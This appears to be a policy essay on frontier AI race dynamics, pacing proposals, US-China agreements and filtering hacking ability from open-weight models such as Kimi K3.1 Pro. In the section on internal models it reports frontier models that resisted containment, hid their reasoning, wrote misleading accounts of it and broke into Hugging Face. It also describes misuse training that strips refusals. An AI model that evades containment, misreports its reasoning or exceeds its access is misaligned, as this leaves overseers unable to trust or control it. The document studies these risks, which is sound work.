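|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 3 months | Half the work done |
| 3 times faster | Normal speed | 3 months | Finished in 2 months, with 1 to spare |
| 3 times faster | 3 times faster | 1 month | Half the work done |
| 1.5 times faster | 3 times faster | 1 month | A quarter of the work done |

If both companies gain the same speed, the leader is no better off than before. The last row is plausible because AI may help less with alignment than with making models more capable. A company can quickly test whether a model writes better code, but people may need weeks to check whether an argument for the model's safety is sound.

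The shorter the lead, the more alignment research must speed up. With a 12-month lead, the company could finish even if alignment research sped up only half as much as the rival did. With a one-month lead, alignment research would have to speed up six times as much as the rival. With no lead, no speedup would be enough. The six-month figure is an assumption, and if the work needed 12 months, even the company in the second row would be a month late.

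The available evidence suggests that rivals are speeding up too. METR judged that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. OpenAI has published figures for its pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast.

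Faster progress shortens a lead even when the gap between two models stays the same. On the test of how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code, a gap of 0.02 used to represent 11 months of OpenAI's progress and now represents less than seven weeks. OpenAI's research has not necessarily become seven times faster, since the test measures only code prediction.

### What companies allow themselves when a rival is less careful

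A company worried about losing its lead may relax its safeguards instead of slowing down. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous AI abilities, lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

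Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge in early 2026 so that it would race its rivals rather than delay a risky model.

Companies reason that stopping achieves little if someone else carries on. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives an example from another dispute. Anthropic refused demands from the US Defense Department, and the department cut its use of Claude. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

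Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the companies helped create the race they now use as an excuse. He argues that they stalled regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more careful than its rival prevents two companies from taking turns lowering their standards without limit. But the least careful developer can still set the level everyone else has to beat, and that level could be very low.

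The companies' argument is also weaker for alignment than for misuse. If a rival's unprotected model will already help a criminal, another company's safeguards prevent less harm. But a rival's misaligned model does not make a second one less dangerous. Suppose two carelessly built models each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Releasing the second raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, so it adds nearly as much risk as the first.

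### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

By late 2026 the leading companies had models well ahead of anything they sold. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it.

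The sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the models, but some public evidence supports the claim about ability. An Anthropic mathematician reportedly used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old.

Some staff thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use.

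Using a model only internally preserves a lead because rivals can't query it to train on its answers, and the company can use it to speed up its own research. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, generating data and running AI agents, and had no plans to release it. The model was noticeably better than earlier ones at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

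But withholding a misaligned model from customers doesn't make it aligned. Inside the company, it may work on the next model's code, data and training, where its faults could do more lasting damage than in a conversation with a customer. It can also harm people outside the company, as OpenAI's internal models did when they broke into Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

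When METR assessed Anthropic, the company said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions are a reasonable way to protect a lead, but they make it harder for the public to judge how the company is using that lead.

Delaying a release also doesn't slow development. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Unless a company slows its training too, it is extending its lead rather than spending it. Anthropic's spokesperson did mention a more useful kind of delay, in which the company delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

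### Whether racing for a longer lead helps

A company could race now so that it has more time for alignment work later. The main objection is that racing brings the danger closer for everyone and makes rivals race harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly accepts this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that a leading company can do more to raise safety standards across the industry, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can raise standards from second place, as Amodei concedes.

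In an invented example, a company that doesn't race would reach the dangerous level in 24 months with a three-month lead. If it raced, it would get there in 15 months with a six-month lead. Racing would add three months to the pause but remove nine months of preparation before it, leaving six fewer months in total.

Racing can still be worthwhile if a month of safety work at the end is worth much more than a month now. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) supports this premise by arguing that models in 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour that matters, so slowing down then would have been like trying to learn about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Greenblatt and Larsen argue for a late pause on similar grounds.

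If a month of the pause is worth *v* months of earlier work, racing is better in this example when

15 + 6v > 24 + 3v

which means that *v* must be greater than 3. That assumes the company really does pause. If there is only an even chance that it will, *v* must be greater than 6.

The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether a company would give up its lead when safety required it. Amodei says that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Some employees at frontier companies told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect companies to continue past the point where they should pause.

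The best reply is that if only careful developers hold back, a careless one will reach the dangerous level first. Anthropic similarly argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries will shape the rules for AI. This is a good reason for a careful developer not to fall far behind, but a much weaker reason to seek a longer lead, since rivals will respond by speeding up and the extra months help only if the developer is willing to spend them on safety.

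### Slowing down together

If competitors slow down at the same time, they only need a lead over those outside the agreement, not over each other. In the earlier example, a company that paused alone would have three months. If all the American developers paused together, their closest rivals would be Chinese companies, which Epoch AI found were seven months behind on average. Six months of alignment work would just fit within that lead, but it would not fit within four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range.

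Amodei has proposed pacing, or slowing development without stopping it. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. But each month of delay still uses up a month of the lead. Fourteen months at half speed, for example, produce seven months of progress, which gains seven months for safety but uses up a seven-month lead. To gain a year or two, the United States would need China to slow down as well. Amodei wants both talks with China and continued controls on chip exports, but China may be less willing to accept limits from a country that is trying to hold it back.

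His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has already begun to allow. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. In November he also proposed legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without adequate human oversight.

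Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Karpf agrees that competition encourages recklessness but doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under a plan from the company in the lead. The objection is fair because the leader benefits if everyone agrees to keep their present positions. It supports having governments set the limits, as Amodei's proposed laws would.

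### Agreeing on what to limit

A joint slowdown needs a measure that every company can use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss and published the company's own figures, even though they would help competitors see where it stood. He wants developers to commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects major new abilities to appear when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale.

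Anthropic responded with its own figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that a complete system would have to address the drawbacks of a limit based on loss. Loss does not capture what a model later gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit while its finished models became more dangerous.

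Companies also calculate loss differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training*, points out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.67, so only the second would appear to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still need to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of their training data.

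Another option is to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) explain that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They prefer to exempt some work so that companies can use the rest of their computing power for safety. Companies would then have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work, so Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless projects than miss ones that speed up AI.

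Outsiders would need to check how companies were using their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how that power is divided, how much AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the AI's actions. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let its outside evaluators monitor them.

### Agreements between states

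*AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, is the most detailed proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

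The deal would spread AI across more companies and countries instead of protecting one leader. If the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the computing capacity they had added since it began, so that neither could use it to prepare for a sudden sprint.

Inspectors can look for large data centres more easily than for new algorithms. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in AI ability, although computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for research. If someone found a way to build superintelligence with few chips, either government could run a secret project that inspectors would probably miss. Readers raised this problem in the discussion of *AI 2040*. One replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case limits on chips would also slow the search for such a method.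 How long an agreement could last depends a great deal on whether that reply is right.

Inspections could also expose military or commercial secrets. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that an AI inspector could examine a site and report only whether it complied. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, and its developers would face the same alignment problem that the agreement was meant to give people time to solve.

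The politics of a coordinated slowdown are at an early stage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that frontier companies have raised the possibility but admitted that none of them can bring one about alone. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two governments respond to an accident but wouldn't limit what either builds.

### Sharing safety research

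Developers can share alignment methods even if they have no agreement and none of them is ahead. If a method is cheap and works on other companies' models, rivals have good reason to adopt it, because a model that ignores its instructions is bad for business. Greenblatt and Larsen list this as one way the world could avoid a misaligned superintelligence.

If an alignment method makes a model much slower or more expensive, a company in a close race may not use it, even when the research is free. Laws could then require every developer to accept the same slowdown and expense. Researchers can also help by making such methods cheaper, which is useful whichever developer is ahead.

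Some safety research also makes models more capable, so publishing it can speed up the race. A company with a long lead might keep such work private for a while. Once rivals have equally capable models, the company has less to lose by publishing, and their models may have the same faults it has learned to fix.

Greenblatt and Larsen consider a more drastic option, in which the leader stops improving its models, lets others overtake it and gives them its safety research. The company could then spend as long as it liked on alignment, and giving up its lead would show governments that it took the danger seriously. But its rivals might not use the research, and Greenblatt and Larsen think few chief executives would allow the plan.

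## Kimi K3.1 Pro and removing dangerous abilities before release

A developer with no lead can still decide what its own model is able to do. If it removes a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, every copy lacks that ability, and the developer doesn't need to monitor users or withdraw the model later. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 by reducing Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

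### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot said the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws rose steadily as it added post-training, according to a summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the practice exercises. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the general coding tasks.

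Moonshot also trained a version without these removals and compared the two on a test of its own. Each task involved a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to write an exploit that could run any code on the target, with the software's usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models:

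| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |

### What the scores imply

Without the removals, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Percentages can understate differences near the top of a scale, so we can also compare the odds of success, which were about 1 to 2 for K3, 9.5 to 1 for the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro and 4.3 to 1 for the published one. On a logarithmic scale of these odds, the removals reduced the gain by 27%.

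K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3. If Moonshot's models improved at a steady pace over that time, the removals set back their hacking ability by 16 to 27 days. That is a useful addition to a general lag of 64 days, but not enough time for most hospitals to replace vulnerable software.

An attacker could also make up some of the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and each attempt were independent, the published version would need between four and five attempts to match the unfiltered version's results with three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the published version may be unable to do some of them no matter how many times it tries.

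The removals kept K3.1 Pro's score on this test below that of DeepSeek's model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. But anyone who wants a model that is better at writing exploits can download DeepSeek's.

K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, all of which required running code on the target, but it never managed to run code on the target in the Chrome tests by UK AISI / CAISI. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that it could break into 81% of real systems. Outsiders can test the published K3.1 Pro, but they can't measure the effect of the removals without the unfiltered version.

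Hacking ability in open-weight models is also rising quickly for reasons that one developer's filter can't change. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 much more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models Irregular had tested before. By the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench, one of the benchmarks.

### Filtering, tamper resistance and misuse tests

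Filtering training data keeps a model from learning dangerous material. The developer has to choose what to remove before training, so it must predict which subjects will turn out to be dangerous.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer takes a model that already has dangerous knowledge and trains it further so that the knowledge is hard to reach and hard for others to restore. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects while leaving its processing of other subjects alone.

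A misuse test measures how dangerous a model is but doesn't make it any safer. The developer trains a private copy to be as harmful as possible, sees what it can do, and then decides whether to publish the original. Testing how often the original refuses harmful requests is much less informative, because users who download the weights can remove the refusals.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The best evidence for filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from the full dataset, and others from versions without documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons.

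The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strict version discarded every flagged document, or about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A more selective version used a small AI classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final stage of training, and discarded about 5% of the documents there. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

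O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on harmless facts related to biological threats, using multiple-choice questions with four options. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they kept only the 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

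On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their general knowledge showed no decline. They also resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, whereas existing tamper-resistant methods usually fail within several hundred steps. Even harmless retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company adapting a model to its own work could remove that protection by accident. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

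Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Adding circuit breaking lowered their scores, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can already find dangerous information get less help from a model that repeats it. A capable model might still help them understand and apply it.

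They also tried teaching the models false biology, which didn't work. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because even wrong biology made them better at guessing.

The experiments have two important limits. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a state or a rich criminal group could do far more. The models were also about 400 times smaller than K3.1 Pro, and a much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

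### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make them. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could retrain the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, High means the model can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also asked whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

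Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the tests. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first removed nearly all of the model's refusals without reducing its abilities. Then they trained one copy to do well in biology, with access to the web, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High:

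| Test | Result after misuse training |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on three |
| SecureBio's four biology tests | About level with o3 on average |
| Professional hacking challenges | Slightly better than before training, but below o3 |
| Five simulated networks | No successes without hints |

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company released it. In biology, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched its scores on most tests. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival models the same misuse training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added.

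Comparisons like this go out of date quickly. Two rival models, Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. The hacking results went out of date even faster. Most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses that later models improved on, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. Within a year, Kimi K3 had succeeded once at AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

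OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The halving had little visible effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. This is compatible with the Deep Ignorance results, because a model can still learn a fact if half of the documents that mention it remain, but not if the filter removes nearly all of them.

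The two studies tested models against very different attackers, one with 17 hours on two chips and the other with a seven-figure budget. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that before testing, developers should state their assumptions about the attacker, including skill, knowledge, money and time. Otherwise a claim that a model resists misuse is hard to interpret. For open-weight models, the assumptions also have to cover better-equipped attackers who may appear later.

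### Why hacking ability is harder to remove

Filtering works best on knowledge that appears in a limited number of recognisable documents. Some of the biology relevant to weapons is like this, but hacking draws on ordinary programming skill. A model that can repair a program's memory errors has also learned a good deal about how to attack the program.

Moonshot wanted to keep that programming skill and seems to have largely succeeded. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot could probably have reduced hacking ability further by removing more coding material, but few customers would want a model that was worse at programming.

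Moonshot's filtering may also have started too late, because it built K3.1 Pro on K3, which had already learned to attack software. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the data before any training.

Removing a model's hacking ability also hurts defenders, because a filtered model would find fewer software flaws. Moonshot argues that open models can help people check old software that rarely gets a security review. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

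A developer that hosts its model could avoid much of this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could filter dangerous knowledge out of the model and let only trusted users connect the model to a database containing that knowledge. A developer that publishes the weights can't control who connects the model to such a database.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly by its low marginal risk: it added little to what people could already do with other models and tools. Moonshot made a similar argument for K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" and that closed models released at least three months earlier were still ahead.

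On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro is 48 points more capable than K3 but 5 points less than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Its release can therefore look like a large increase in danger or none at all, depending on which model it is compared with. Zhang notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

Small increases also add up. If each release raises the expected harm by a fraction ε compared with the release before it, then after *n* releases the harm has grown from R₀ to

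Rₙ = R₀ × (1 + ε)ⁿ

A developer might reasonably call a 5% increase small. But after 15 such releases the expected harm has doubled, and after 30 it has more than quadrupled, even though no developer took a large step. In this ratchet, each release becomes the baseline for the next, and nobody can take back the earlier ones.

Moonshot's approach has the same weakness, because the best closed models keep improving. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of hacking tasks, a developer that always stayed three months behind could publish models able to handle tasks 64% as long as those the best closed models can handle. That limit would grow nearly sixfold in a year. Closed models are also a lenient baseline, because their safeguards keep attackers from using them freely.

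Marginal risk is still worth considering for a single release. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another prevents little harm and deprives researchers and defenders of its benefits. A developer that considered only absolute risk might withhold a model less dangerous than those already available.

The ratchet comes from moving the baseline after every release, so one remedy is to keep comparing new models with the tools available on a fixed date. Another is to add an absolute limit. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk because a series of releases could otherwise reach high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI's High threshold could serve as such a limit, though any limit loses much of its value once a rival publishes a model above it.

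### Which developers remove dangerous abilities

Removing an ability doesn't require a lead over attackers, but every developer near the frontier has to do it. If five developers each had a 90% chance of removing an ability, the chance that all five did would be only 59%. With ten developers, it would be 35%.

Filtering a new model also can't keep abilities from attackers who can already get them from older models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so other developers can now use filtering only to hold back hacking abilities beyond that model's level. Filtering may achieve more in biology, if open-weight models have not yet learned the most dangerous material.

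Developers' practices differ widely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. The table includes their findings on Meta and Mistral, which date from July 2025:

| Developer | What it did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss and tested it after misuse training | Wallace and colleagues |
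| Moonshot | Removed security material from K3.1 Pro's later training and published the effect | Maier |
| Z.ai | Trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, then delayed the weights for two weeks of safety work | Axios |
| Meta | Published its latest Llama models without a public assessment against its own safety framework | Özcan and colleagues |
| Mistral | Published a framework for moderating users' inputs, without tests for dangerous abilities | Özcan and colleagues |

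O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers, including Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

### What could persuade the others

Developers have a commercial reason not to filter, because customers value a model's ability to find software flaws. Z.ai, for example, advertised GLM-5.3's hacking scores and offered to scan open-source projects with a GLM model. If only one company filters, it loses some of those customers to rivals that don't. Losing customers is a bigger obstacle than the extra computation, which was less than 1% for the Deep Ignorance filter.

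Publishing the results of filtering could help. Maier suggests asking other developers for the comparison that Moonshot made between versions of a model with and without the removals. Governments or large customers could require this comparison and have outside testers examine both versions. That would show whether a developer had really reduced a dangerous ability or only removed a few documents. It would not help with a developer whose customers don't ask for the comparison.

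Licences are a weak substitute for removing dangerous abilities. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that some companies selling access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms may influence a hosting company, but a criminal can ignore them. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's models, which the Chinese military allegedly used although the licence prohibited it.

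Laws that apply to every competitor could remove the disadvantage of being the only developer to filter. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages developers of open-weight models to add safeguards before release, and Mistral has reportedly committed to it. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

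China's rules may matter most, because the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. In October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or alters malware, and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites risks to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Moonshot announced its removals about a week later, but there is no public evidence that the draft prompted them. If the final rules treat publishing weights as an export, they could require Z.ai and DeepSeek to limit their models' hacking ability too. They could also lead Chinese companies to keep their most capable models closed. That would slow the spread of hacking ability, but it would leave defenders elsewhere with weaker models to run on their own machines.
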